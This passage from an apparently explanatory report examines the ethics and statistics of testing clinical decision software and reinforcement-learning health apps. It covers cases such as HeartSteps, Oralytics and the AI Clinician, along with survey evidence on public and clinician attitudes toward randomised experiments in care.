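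The label seems harmless for many such tests. Suppose a hospital tests whether a friendlier letter raises the share of patients who come for a flu vaccination from 30% to 35%. Every patient gets a polite letter, whichever version they are sent. The hospital needs about 2,750 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, and a large hospital can send that many letters in a few weeks.

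The speed comes from measuring something common that happens soon. If an alert raised the death rate from 1.0% to 1.2%, the hospital would need about 85,000 patients to have the same chance of detecting it. A rapid test of an alert will therefore usually measure what doctors do, such as ordering a test or recording a diagnosis, rather than what happens to patients.

The kidney alert shows how misleading that could be. With the alert, doctors recorded the injury for 70% of patients instead of 63%, and more patients had urine tests and repeat blood tests. A study of about 1,400 patients would have had an 80% chance of detecting the improvement in recording, and recruiting them would have taken roughly five months at the trial's average rate. At two hospitals more patients died with the alert, but a quality team that measured only recording and testing would have declared it a success and installed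 it everywhere.

Wouters and colleagues point out that people often place quality improvement in a grey zone between care and research, where patients lack the extensive protections of research participants. In practice, those protections do not necessarily include consent. Patients in SMART and the kidney trial were no more able to refuse than patients in a hospital's A/B test, and of the studies described so far that randomised routine care, only SUPPORT asked families first. But because SMART and the kidney trial counted as research, a committee examined their plans, they were publicly registered before enrolling anyone, outsiders saw the results as they came in, and an investigator had to report unexpected deaths.

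A quality team can adopt most of those protections voluntarily and match them to the risk. Testing the wording of a flu letter, for example, doesn't need a committee meeting. But somebody has to judge the risk before the test, and Wilson's experience suggests that this is hardest when the answer seems clear. In *Researchers and IRBs reconsider minimal risk after trial results*, he argues that "things we now consider 'quality improvement' deserve closer evaluation", including programmes to reduce falls or readmissions, which seem obviously good but might have unintended consequences.

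It would be sensible to distinguish these tests by what the message can cause a clinician to do. A letter about a vaccination that every guideline recommends can do little harm beyond annoyance. An alert that may lead a doctor to stop a drug, start fluids or turn attention away from another patient can affect survival. A hospital testing such an alert should count deaths as well as measure how clinicians respond to it, even if it has to pool its results with other hospitals to have enough patients.

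### A language model in Nairobi's clinics

Decision support based on a large language model is well on the risky side of that line because it can comment on almost any part of a consultation. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) evaluates one such tool, AI Consult, at Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs primary and urgent care clinics in Nairobi.

Penda had first used decision trees in its records system to remind clinicians about some common conditions, but fixed rules could not cover the variety of patients who came in. It then built an early assistant on a language model. Some aspects of care improved after clinicians received the model's feedback, but Penda found it hard to fit the feedback into consultations. It wanted the next version to intervene at key decisions without producing so many alerts that clinicians stopped reading them, and it worked closely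 with clinicians to increase use.

The 2025 study, a collaboration with OpenAI, compared patient visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. The researchers described it as quality improvement and reported fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment when clinicians had the tool.

This is encouraging, and more directly relevant to patients than a count of recorded diagnoses, but fewer errors in clinical notes does not necessarily mean that more patients recover. If the tool also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, reviewers may find fewer errors in them even where the treatment was the same. The kidney alert had improved record-keeping without improving survival. A company that supplies the model also has an interest in the result, which is a good reason for a second trial run by independent researchers.

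One problem with randomising clinicians instead of patients is that patients see whoever is free and may not know that the clinician in the next room has software that theirs lacks. Patients seen without the software are no worse off than under the clinic's previous care, so the risk lies mainly with those whose clinician follows a bad suggestion from it. The clinicians are subjects too, since the study counts their mistakes. An employer that runs such a test should keep individual results out of performance reviews, because staff who fear those reviews may find it hard to refuse to take part, or may start writing notes to suit the reviewers.

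Penda's successive tools also show why one trial will rarely be enough. A result for one version of an assistant does not automatically apply to the next, which may use a different model or interrupt clinicians at different moments. Each substantial change is in effect a new treatment, and the clinic can learn whether it helps only if someone goes without it for a while. If an earlier version has already proved better than ordinary care, it is hard to defend leaving some clinicians with no tool, and it is fairer to compare the new version with the old one.

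## Learning algorithms in use, and learning from records instead

Penda Health improved its assistant by replacing one version with the next. Some health programs instead adjust themselves during use, changing how likely they are to choose each option as results come in. The best-documented ones make small choices, such as whether to send a message to someone's phone. They use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, scores the results and shifts towards the actions that score well.

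### Prompts to walk

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages physical activity. At each decision time, it either sends an activity suggestion or sends nothing. According to *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026), the app uses Thompson sampling with a model of how a person's response depends on circumstances such as the time of day, the weather and recent activity. The chance of a suggestion can therefore be high on a dry afternoon and low for the same person that evening.

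*Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) gives early results for eight participants in a pilot of the app's second version. They first wore an activity tracker for a week without suggestions, and averaged 288 steps in the half hour after a decision time. In later weeks they averaged 413, and seven of the eight walked more. This is weak evidence that the suggestions worked and no evidence that the learning algorithm helped. There was no comparison group, and people who have just joined an activity study may well walk more anyway. The later average also seems to mix moments when the software sent a suggestion with moments when it didn't.

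Comparing those two kinds of moment would be fairer, because chance decided between them. Researchers call a study built on this comparison a micro-randomised trial, in which chance decides many times whether the same person gets the treatment. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes one that tests parts of HeartSteps in cardiac rehabilitation. Twice a day for about three months, the software has a fixed 50% chance of sending an activity suggestion. The researchers use the data to set the starting estimates for a learning algorithm in a later trial. Even after a decade of HeartSteps studies, they collect data at fixed odds before letting an algorithm change the odds for a new group of patients.

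### Prompts to brush

Oralytics is an app that prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports how its algorithm behaved in a trial of 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) mentions an earlier pilot with ten people. Each participant in the larger trial got an electric toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day for 70 days, the software chose whether to send a prompt an hour before the person usually brushed. Every Sunday it re-estimated the effect of a prompt using all participants' data so far, so the first participants' brushing affected how likely later participants were to get a prompt.

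An ethics committee approved the consent procedures, and participants had to be willing to let the toothbrush record them at home. All participants got the app, so the trial had no comparison group.

Rules for federally funded trials required the investigators to register the intervention, including the algorithm, beforehand. They could not easily improvise repairs during the trial without changing the intervention, so they decided in advance how to handle failures, which were fairly common.

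| Fault | Days | People affected each day | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning software went down | 4 | 23 or 24 | The phone used the last schedule of prompts it had stored |
| Software could not read its own database | 3 | 1, 1 and 5 | A coin flip decided each prompt |
| Data from the app did not arrive | 8 | 1 | The software left the incomplete data out of its updates |

A separate engineering fault made the data from seven participants unusable.

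Trella and colleagues then tested whether the algorithm had really learned anything, using a method from *Did we personalize?* (2023). They built a simulation from the trial's data, removed the effect of a prompt in one kind of situation, and ran it 500 times to see what range of estimates the algorithm would produce if there were nothing to learn there. In the real trial, its estimate moved well outside that range for people who were brushing poorly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. It had apparently learned that an evening prompt helped them. It had also learned that a morning prompt didn't help people who were already brushing well, had received several prompts and had opened the app.

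The estimate for another situation rose steadily, but the rise turned out to be what chance alone would produce. Anyone watching it week by week during the trial would probably have thought the algorithm was making progress.

The simulation also compared the algorithm with one that learned about each person separately. People brushed for an average of 69.7 seconds per occasion when the algorithm learned from everyone and 69.4 seconds when it learned separately, so separate learning brought no benefit with 140 decisions per person. But the simulation assumed that a prompt never makes anyone brush less. That is plausible for toothbrushing, but a drug simulation that made the same assumption could not reveal harm. None of these results shows whether participants' teeth became healthier.

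*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares Oralytics with MiWaves, an app that aims to reduce cannabis use. The MiWaves trial enrolled 122 people aged 18 to 25 for 30 days, and its algorithm updated daily. In both trials the probability of a prompt had to stay within set bounds, and monitoring never found it outside them. But on the first day of the MiWaves trial, staff removed some fraudulent participants and nobody passed this on to the learning software. Its list of participants was therefore wrong, and one person received the option meant for another. This mistake hardly matters with phone messages, but it could be fatal with drug doses.

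### Adjusting pain therapy

Piette, Newman and colleagues (2022), in *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, tested software with more influence over treatment. Their patients had chronic back pain and received cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change thoughts and habits that make pain harder to live with. The usual course is ten weekly one-hour sessions. In the adaptive version, software used patients' feedback, including daily step counts, to choose the intensity and form of their support.

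The trial's protocol, published under the same main title, gave a target of 320 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Dillard reports a final number of 278, with more of them in the adaptive group, in *Study: AI-Based Treatment May Benefit Patients with Chronic Pain*. According to Psychiatric News' *Artificial Intelligence May Help More Patients Access Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Pain* (2022), the adaptive version used less therapist time and its results were noninferior to those of standard telephone therapy. Noninferior means the trial ruled out results that were worse by more than a margin the investigators set beforehand.

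This is the most useful of the three results for a health service, since only about half of the department's patients could see a trained therapist. It is also the only one that compares an adaptive service with ordinary treatment. But it doesn't show that the learning caused the time savings. Perhaps many patients don't need ten full sessions, and a fixed plan of fewer or shorter ones would have saved as much time with the same results. Testing this would have required a third group on such a plan.

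Exploration carried a real risk here, because a patient who got too little support might have stayed in pain for longer. But the step counts arrived daily, so the software could respond before the course ended.

### Why small choices came first

The Oralytics software made about 11,000 choices in ten months, 140 for each person. The hospital comparing two infection drugs makes one choice per patient and would need eleven years to make as many. It also waits thirty days for each result, whereas the software received toothbrush data by the next morning. Repeated choices for one person are weaker evidence than the same number of choices for different people, but they let researchers compare how the same person responds to different choices, which is impossible once one of the drugs has cured the infection.

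*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) also stresses reversibility. A system that sends low-stakes messages can learn cautiously during use, while one that chooses drugs or devices may need evidence beforehand and close oversight. London's test for admissible treatments is easy to pass when the options are a message and no message.

Messages can still do some harm, since people who get too many may ignore them or give up on the app. This also complicates the statistics, because a message sent today may make later ones less effective.

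Learning algorithms need quick results, which are usually stand-ins for health. HeartSteps counted steps over half an hour. MiWaves scored people's engagement with the app and its prompts, although its purpose was to reduce cannabis use. If a funny message makes people open the app more often without reducing their cannabis use, the software will still send more funny messages. Zhao treats whether improving such a score leads to lasting health as a separate question that needs its own evidence.

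### Limits that designers can build in

For more serious treatments, designers can restrict what the software may do while it learns. The simplest restriction is a list of permitted treatments for each kind of patient. The software cannot order anything else, even if it estimates that another treatment would work better. This is a strong guarantee, but only if someone has drawn up the list properly and keeps it up to date, and if the patient's record shows anything that would rule a drug out.

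Some designers might try to get the same effect by deducting points for dangerous choices. Zhao warns against this because software that maximises a total score can still choose a dangerous treatment if its expected benefit outweighs the deduction. Suppose a recovery adds 1 point and a severe reaction deducts 10. A drug that raises the chance of recovery by 30 percentage points and causes a severe reaction in 2% of patients scores 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Because this is above zero, the software prescribes the drug. Removing the drug from the software's options would prevent this, whatever the drug scored.

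Probability bounds, or clipping, keep each option's chance of being chosen above a minimum and below a maximum. They mainly protect the ability to learn. If the results of two options vary equally, a study that assigns them 90:10 needs about 2.8 times as many decisions as one that assigns them 50:50 to reach the same precision, and a study that assigns them 99:1 needs about 25 times as many. Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025), in *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, show how to choose a minimum that gives a study enough power without losing much of the benefit of personalising. They tried the method on data from two micro-randomised trials, one on promoting physical activity and one on treating bipolar disorder.

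Their guarantee assumes that designers know the form in which a prompt's effect wears off with repetition and recovers after a break. It also assumes that each option has the same underlying effect in everyone, and that people differ only in how that effect wears off and recovers. Whether or not those assumptions hold, a minimum probability for each option guarantees that some patients will get a bad option if there is one. Like any exploration floor, it makes long-run outcomes worse than if the best option were always chosen.

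A cautious start matters most when the software chooses a dose. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, calculate how large the first dose may be before anyone has been treated. Their rule can be written as

$$\text{effect of first dose} \le \frac{\tau}{m + \kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}}$$

Here the effect is a fraction of the full dose's effect, and $\tau$ is the worst side effect the designers will tolerate, on a numerical scale. The worst plausible average side effect at full dose is $m$, $\kappa$ limits how widely patients' side effects vary around the average, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of exceeding $\tau$. If $\tau$ is 10, $m$ is 20, $\kappa$ is 4 and $\delta$ is 5%, the first patient may get a dose with about 34% of the full effect. If later results show that a similar patient's average side effect at full dose is at most 8, the limit rises to about 56%.

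In *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials*, Kanrar, Li and colleagues (2025) assign the first participants to doses with equal odds and start adapting only afterwards. This reduces the risk of drawing conclusions too early, but about as many of those participants receive the highest dose as the lowest.

Once results are coming in, a designer can also constrain expected harm by allowing only doses whose average side effect stays below a set limit. Dragazis and Pacchiano point out that many patients can exceed the limit even when the average does not. If a dose has an average side effect of 9 where the limit is 10, and individual results have a standard deviation of 4, the dose is allowed, yet about 40% of patients would exceed the limit. Their method instead requires each patient to have a high probability of staying below the limit, and in their experiments this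 greatly reduced the number of violations.

Even under this stricter guarantee, up to 50 patients in 1,000 can exceed the limit when $\delta$ is 5%. The guarantee also assumes that the designers already know how the effect grows with the dose, and that this curve has the same shape for everyone. A patient who clears the drug unusually slowly might not fit the curve, and a cautious start based on it would then be less cautious than intended.

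Kanrar and colleagues weigh benefit against safety and set no limit on harm, so a large enough benefit can outweigh any amount of harm. Suppose a low dose scores 50 for benefit and 90 for safety, and a high dose scores 60 and 70. With equal weights, the low dose scores higher overall, 70 to 65. If benefit counts for 80% of the total, the high dose scores higher, 62 to 58. Weighting benefit this heavily may suit cancer treatment, where patients often accept serious side effects for a better chance of survival.

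The last safeguard is to return to standard care when something goes wrong. This guarantees the patient a treatment people agreed on beforehand, but only if someone notices the fault and the standard treatment is safe for this patient. Oralytics could fall back on a coin flip because neither option was dangerous. A hospital could not safely do the same if its software failed to load a patient's record, since the record might show that her kidneys cannot clear one of the drugs. The order would have to go back to her doctor.

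A fallback may also miss a more worrying kind of failure, in which the software runs without error messages but learns the wrong thing. Trella and colleagues monitored mainly for technical faults such as crashes and malformed data. When they classified threats to learning, they explicitly left out causes such as poor starting assumptions or a change in the people using the app.

### Exploring through advice

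The systems described so far carried out their own choices. When software only advises a doctor, she can overrule it, which may be good for patients. In an example from *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* (Della Penna, 2026), half the patients need one treatment, half need another, and only the clinician can tell which. Assigning everyone the same treatment would be right for only half of them, while advising clinicians to use their own judgement would be right for all of them.

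He concludes that designers must decide whether they want the best results from advice as doctors actually use it, or want to learn which treatment would be best if everyone received it as assigned. Today's patients may care more about how well the advice works in practice, while regulators and future patients may want an answer that holds in other hospitals too.

When doctors override the system's suggestions, the measured difference between the drugs shrinks, which makes that second kind of answer harder to get. Analysts can correct for this. If doctors follow four suggestions in five, suggesting A raises the share of patients who take it from 20% to 80%, so analysts divide the measured difference by 0.6, and 6 points becomes 10.

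The correction works only if the drugs differ by the same amount for patients whose doctors follow the advice and those whose doctors don't. Suppose A is 10 points better for most patients but 40 points better for the fifth who have a warning sign that only their doctors can see. Doctors always prescribe A when they see the sign and otherwise follow the software's suggestion. The corrected estimate is 10 points, but the average over all patients is 16. A hospital that relied on that estimate and let the software prescribe B directly would do more harm than it expected.

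The correction also becomes useless when doctors mostly ignore the advice. If suggesting A raises its use only from 48% to 52%, analysts have to divide by 0.04, which multiplies any chance error by 25. In such cases, Della Penna's algorithm gives the whole possible range as its estimate until the data are good enough to narrow it.

A separate problem arises when the doctor doesn't know that the software is exploring. Suppose the results favour A, but Thompson's rule recommends B for 15 patients in 100, and doctors accept 19 recommendations in 20. About 14 patients then get B from doctors who think it was recommended because it is better for them. The usual reassurance that a doctor made the final decision means little here, because she based her decision on a false premise and couldn't tell the patient about a random draw she didn't know about.

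Hidden exploration may also mislead doctors. A doctor who sees B recommended for one patient in seven may look for what those patients have in common and infer a pattern that isn't there.

Zhao asks researchers to report the probabilities used in randomisation rather than leave them hidden in the software. The doctor using the software has an even better claim to know them. The screen could show that results so far slightly favour A, that both drugs are acceptable for this patient, and that the computer has drawn B so that the hospital can learn more. Many doctors would then choose A, and the hospital would learn more slowly. The hospital could reduce this conflict by first asking the doctor whether she has a preference and drawing only if she has none. This wouldn't work for a drug that most doctors have a view about, but in that case the software should probably have to give them convincing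 reasons.

### What records can show

A hospital might avoid exploring altogether by using the records it already has. Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would have fared under one treatment rule, using data collected while doctors followed another. One method, importance sampling, gives extra weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them.

In the hospital's records from its year of treatment by habit, for example, B looked 15 points worse than A only because doctors gave B to sicker patients. To estimate how many patients would have recovered if everyone had received A, an analyst takes each group of similar patients and divides the number who recovered on A by the share who received it.

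| | Share who got A | Recovered on A | Estimated recoveries if all had got A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 mild cases | 75% | 405 | 405 ÷ 0.75 = 540 |
| 400 severe cases | 25% | 60 | 60 ÷ 0.25 = 240 |
| All 1,000 | | 465 | 780 (78%) |

The same calculation for B also gives 78%, so the false difference disappears, but only because the records say who was severely ill.

The method is much harder to use when treatment involves a series of decisions. Suppose doctors adjust a patient's drugs twelve times during a stay in intensive care, and each time there is an even chance that they do what the new rule would have done. Only one stay in 4,096 would then follow the rule throughout. A database of 20,000 stays would contain about five such stays, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on their outcomes.

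Analysts can instead build a model that predicts each patient's outcome under the new rule. The estimates are steadier, but they are wrong if the model is wrong. Doubly robust methods combine the model with the weights and can tolerate an error in either one. Zhao recommends reporting several kinds of estimate, but warns that their agreement proves little by itself, since they rely on the same assumptions. If severity is missing from the records, all the estimates may be wrong in the same direction.

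### The AI Clinician

In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and four colleagues published the AI Clinician, the best-known attempt to learn from records how to treat patients. It was designed for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure may fall dangerously low. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. The software searched intensive care records for the strategy for giving fluids and vasopressors that would lead to the best outcomes.

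Sepsis suits this kind of work because doctors change the treatment repeatedly, the outcome matters and large databases exist. It is also especially prone to confounding by indication because, as Zhao points out, the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons the record only partly captures. A doctor may notice that a patient's skin has become blotchy, raise the vasopressor dose and never write down why. If the patient dies, the record shows a high dose followed by a death. Software trained on many such cases may rate high doses as dangerous.

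In 2019 a group that included three of the AI Clinician's authors published guidelines for this kind of research. Zhao cites their advice that researchers should give clinical reasons for their choice of outcomes, treatments and time steps before comparing algorithms. They should also check that the data can support the comparison before searching for the best strategy. Otherwise, an algorithm can find a rule that is optimal by its own score but makes no clinical sense.

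Researchers often check such software by measuring how often it agrees with doctors. High agreement is reassuring about safety, but a program that always agreed would be no use. Comparing outcomes is also unreliable, because patients whose treatment happened to match the software's advice might have done better anyway. If doctors and software both choose moderate doses for straightforward cases and differ over the difficult ones, the matching patients will mostly be those who were already likely to survive.

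Zhao finds that the field has produced many treatment strategies but very little evidence from using them. Studies in acute care commonly learn a strategy from one or two databases and report its estimated benefit. Zhao considers this a useful early result that can show what deserves testing and what the data cannot support, but it is misleading to describe the estimate as an improvement in care.

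### Choices that doctors rarely made

More records may not show how well a treatment works if doctors rarely chose it. Suppose only 20 of the 10,000 sepsis patients in a database started a vasopressor very early, and 16 of the 20 survived. The true survival rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. A database ten times as large might contain 200 such patients, which would narrow the range. But the doctors presumably had a reason for this unusual choice, and the larger database may not record that reason any better. If no doctor ever made the choice, any estimate of its effect comes from the model's assumptions alone.

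Searching for the best strategy makes this worse. If 25 rarely used treatments all had a true survival rate of 70%, and each was tried on 20 patients, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one would show survival of 90% or more by luck. Software that picks the treatment with the highest observed survival would then recommend it.

Newer algorithms that learn from records mark down any treatment with little data behind it, which makes them less likely to recommend one that only looked good by chance. They also stay close to what doctors already do. They cannot discover that an unusual treatment is better, because the records lack the evidence, and they cannot correct for facts missing from the record. Finding out whether such a treatment is better eventually requires giving it to patients and comparing the results, preferably in a trial.

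Records are far more useful when the original treatments were chosen at random. In the cardiac rehabilitation study, the software sends each activity suggestion with a probability of 50%, so an analyst doesn't have to guess why one person got a suggestion and another did not. Sending and not sending also both occur often in every kind of situation. The researchers can use these records to test the next algorithm on a computer before using it with any patient. A hospital that randomised its two drugs for a year would gain the same advantage, and could later use the data to evaluate rules that nobody had thought of at the time.

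### High-stakes treatment at the bedside

Some learning software operates outside registered trials. Trella and colleagues cite a fitness app and a project to increase engagement in mental health, both of which involve choices much like those in HeartSteps. Zhao's review, however, describes no bedside system that explores high-stakes treatments outside a trial. Zhao writes that most reinforcement learning in healthcare uses records because unsafe exploration is unacceptable. The review is selective and covers the literature only to 2025, so a hospital could be running such a system that the review missed.

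The methods for limiting harm are at an early stage too. Dragazis and Pacchiano tested theirs on synthetic and existing data, and Kanrar and colleagues used simulations and data from a trial for alopecia, a form of hair loss. Neither group has shown how its safeguards perform when a nurse enters a weight in pounds instead of kilograms or a laboratory result arrives late.

The hospital's plan to keep learning indefinitely about two infection drugs would therefore go well beyond the systems with published results, even though both drugs are ordinary. Zhao suggests moving in stages. The hospital could first record what the software would have chosen, without showing anyone, and compare its predictions with what happened. It could then let doctors see the advice, with no exploration, and study how often they overrule it and why. It would test the software in a controlled study, where a patient's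 treatment might depend on a random draw, only after those two stages.

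## What patients, the public and clinicians accept

Patients and staff could object to the random draw even if the hospital introduced its software in careful stages. Researchers have studied such objections mainly by asking people how appropriate they find hypothetical decisions. The answers depend heavily on how the researchers ask the question.

### Objecting to the comparison

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people in the United States. In the first study, 413 people read about a hospital director who wants to prevent deadly infections from catheters. Some read that the director will print safety precautions on every doctor's badge, and others that a poster of the precautions will go up in every treatment room. The rest read that the director will run an experiment, assigning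 patients at random to a doctor with a badge or a room with a poster. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the average rating was 3.93 for the badge, 4.35 for the poster and 2.74 for the experiment.

In another scenario, similar to the hospital's choice between drugs A and B, "Doctor Jones" gives all his patients one approved blood pressure drug, gives them all another, or assigns the two at random. People rated random assignment almost one standard deviation lower than giving everyone the same drug, although nothing suggested that either drug was better. In a later version, patients at a walk-in clinic saw whichever doctor was free, and some doctors prescribed A and others B, so a patient's drug depended on chance even without an experiment. The gap shrank by about a third. When the researchers repeated this version with people recruited through a different service,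 the gap was only 0.15 standard deviations and just missed statistical significance.

In four experiments, researchers also analysed the comments participants gave to explain their ratings. Of those who read about a randomised test, 18% complained that nobody had asked or told the patients, and 24% objected to experimenting, with phrases such as "playing with lives". Of the 791 who read about a single policy, fewer than 1% mentioned consent and one person objected to experimenting. Yet none of the descriptions mentioned consent, and every patient would get an untested policy either way.

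This inconsistency, which Meyer and colleagues call a puzzle, may arise because people have absorbed the existing rules, which let a doctor prescribe either drug on her own judgement but usually require a committee's approval to randomise. That would explain the ratings without showing that the rules are right. Nearly 10% of participants also believed that experts already know what works, or should. They may see a doctor who runs an experiment as less competent than one who simply picks a drug.

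### Comparing an experiment with its worst arm

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that comparing average ratings can make people appear averse to experiments when nobody is. Suppose 30% of people cannot eat dairy and another 30% cannot eat peanuts. Then 30% would object to a dairy dessert and 30% to a peanut dessert, but 60% would object to a random draw between the two. They object only because they might get the dessert they cannot eat.

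The same thing can happen with ratings. Suppose half the public rates drug A at 2 and drug B at 4, the other half does the reverse, and everyone rates the experiment at 2. Each drug averages 3 and the experiment averages 2, although nobody rates the experiment below the drug they like less. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore compare the experiment with each person's own less-liked option. Meyer's participants had each rated only one option, so they had to estimate this comparison by pairing ratings from different people. They found no aversion to the experiment in seven of the nine scenarios, where it averaged 3.48 and the worse option 3.44.

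Those seven scenarios left out the catheter checklist and the blood pressure drugs, the two set in ordinary hospital and clinic care. The critics accept that the aversion in these two remains after their correction, but they attribute it to how the scenarios were described. They argue that Doctor Jones seems unsure how to treat his patients only in the experimental version, where he may also be breaking the law by running a trial without oversight.

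Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020), in *Critical Condition*, report six studies of corporate policies and experiments. When people accepted every policy in an experiment, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception or lacked consent. When they rejected one of the policies, they also rejected the experiment, though less strongly. In *Reply to Mislavsky et al* (2019), Meyer's group objected that these experiments were low-stakes.

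Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then asked 1,955 people to rate and rank all three options together, so the study did not have to pair ratings from different people. Three of the five scenarios show how much the choice of measure matters.

| | Walk-in clinic, two drugs | Safety checklist | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|---|
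| Average rating of the two options | 3.95 | 3.99 | 3.80 |
| Average rating of each person's less-liked option | 3.86 | 3.63 | 3.31 |
| Average rating of the experiment | 3.47 | 3.33 | 3.62 |
| Rated the experiment below both options | 40% | 37% | 22% |
| Ranked the experiment best | 59% | 37% | 42% |
| Ranked the experiment worst | 37% | 46% | 31% |

People rated the self-driving car experiment below the average rating of the options but above the less-liked option, so both sides of the dispute can cite the result as support. They rated the experiment comparing two drugs below either drug, so the critics' statistical objection fails in the case most like the hospital's.

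But 59% of the people who read about the two drugs ranked the experiment first. The ratings and rankings are consistent because people who disliked the experiment could rate it far below the drugs, while those who preferred it could rate it only slightly above them, since the drugs already averaged nearly 4. If these people voted on the hospital's trial, it would win, but it would still face complaints, because 27% called the experiment inappropriate while objecting to neither drug.

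### Wording, Covid and real decisions

Mažar and two colleagues in Denmark ran seven further studies with 5,200 people (*Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, 2023). According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, the aversion appeared only in the exact repeat of an original study, not in the six that changed the wording, gave people more ways to respond or recruited them in other countries. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply that participants had to read long descriptions of hospitals and rate each one on six dimensions, which may have made them too inattentive to give informative answers. Either way, the hospital should not assume that ratings of Doctor Jones would apply to its own trial, because it would describe that trial in different words.

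Vogt, Heck and colleagues used the largest set of medical scenarios in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (BMJ Open, 2024). Between August 2020 and February 2021 they surveyed 2,909 members of the public and 2,149 clinicians at Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system. Just over half of the clinicians were registered nurses and 15% were doctors. Depending on the scenario and the group, 28% to 57% of people rated the experiment below both of the options it compared, and 6% to 35% rated it above both.

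These two ranges exaggerate the imbalance somewhat, because someone who gives both drugs the top score can show aversion to the experiment by rating it lower but cannot show a preference for it. The rankings avoid this problem, and for the safety checklist, more people still ranked the experiment last (48%) than first (32%).

Aversion was lowest for trials of Covid drugs and vaccines, where the trial's average rating was not significantly below that of the less-liked option. Vogt and colleagues had expected that people might object less to trials for a new disease, because nobody could think the right drug was already obvious. The drug results fit this explanation, but people did object to experiments on mask rules and on how to position patients on ventilators, even though Covid was just as new in those cases. Even in the best-liked scenario, at least 28% of people were averse to the experiment.

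All these people were judging someone else's hypothetical decision. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, compared such judgements with a real choice. They studied a German programme that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. The programme could send a new kind of letter, put a reminder inside the appliance, or assign the two at random.

| Question | Chose the experiment |
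|---|---|
| Which option is morally most appropriate? | 39% |
| Which option would you choose? | 61% |
| Which option should 200 real households get? (public) | 72% |
| The same real choice (75 policy-makers and welfare staff) | 67% |

Many people evidently feel some moral discomfort about an experiment but would still run it to get the answer. The real choice also gave participants a selfish reason to want information, since they might later earn money by predicting how households behaved. They were also choosing for strangers, and a decision about refrigerator vouchers is very different from one about treating a serious infection. The study is therefore better evidence of how managers might decide than of how patients would feel.

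### Whether patients want to be asked first

By 2017, surveys in the United States and Spain suggested that most of the public favoured written consent even for low-risk trials in routine care. Dal-Ré, Carcas and colleagues, in *Patients' beliefs regarding informed consent for low-risk pragmatic trials*, cite this finding as their reason for asking patients. They also point out that requiring written consent can leave a trial with too few participants to give a clear answer, or cause it to close early.

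People who prefer a signed form may still tolerate a weaker form of consent. *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* reports a survey of the American public about trials that seek consent after randomisation, and only for the new treatment. Most respondents found this ethically acceptable, whether or not the description used the usual language of randomised trials. Fewer said they would be comfortable with it in a more emotionally charged scenario, though comfort was still fairly high.

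The treatment in that survey was a common food supplement, and its researchers could only speculate about riskier treatments. The 44 parents from a neonatal trial were evenly divided over the same design. They differed from the survey's participants in many ways besides risk, so the contrast is only weak evidence that people accept the design less readily when the treatment is riskier.

Patients also care how much their doctor can still decide during a trial. Courtright, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *Willingness to participate in pragmatic dialysis trials*, asked 200 dialysis patients and 203 kidney specialists whether they would want their unit to join a trial of blood pressure treatment. They varied the trial's features and found that the doctor's freedom to decide and the approach to consent both affected the answers. A hospital that lets doctors exempt a patient from randomisation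 may therefore make its trial somewhat safer and some patients more willing to join.

Honest information can make patients less willing to join a study. *Study design factors influencing patients' willingness to participate in clinical research* (2020) reports an experiment in which patients of a university hospital were given descriptions of invented studies, with details varied at random. Patients were less willing to join when the description said that experts did not know which treatment was better, while random assignment made no difference. The researchers took this as a sign that patients misunderstood equipoise, but some may have understood it. A patient who would join a study to get a promising new treatment has less reason to do so once she hears that it may be no better than the old one.

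Others may accept randomisation because they do not believe it will apply to them. *Free Testing and PrEP without Outing Myself to Parents* (2018) surveyed adolescent men who have sex with men about trials of HIV-prevention drugs. Just over half thought random assignment was fair, but 60% also believed that the researcher would assign them according to what was best for their health. High approval of randomisation is much less reassuring if many of those who approve expect the researcher to choose their treatment for them.

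### What clinicians and trialists accept

Clinicians seem to like the idea of a learning health system more than its methods. In an earlier survey of 126 Geisinger employees, 98% agreed that evidence supports the need for one. But when Meyer and colleagues showed Geisinger's healthcare staff the checklist and blood pressure drug scenarios, the staff rated the experiments well below the single policies, with a gap about as large as the public's. The two samples were different, and the question in the earlier survey did not mention random assignment, which may be why nearly everyone agreed.

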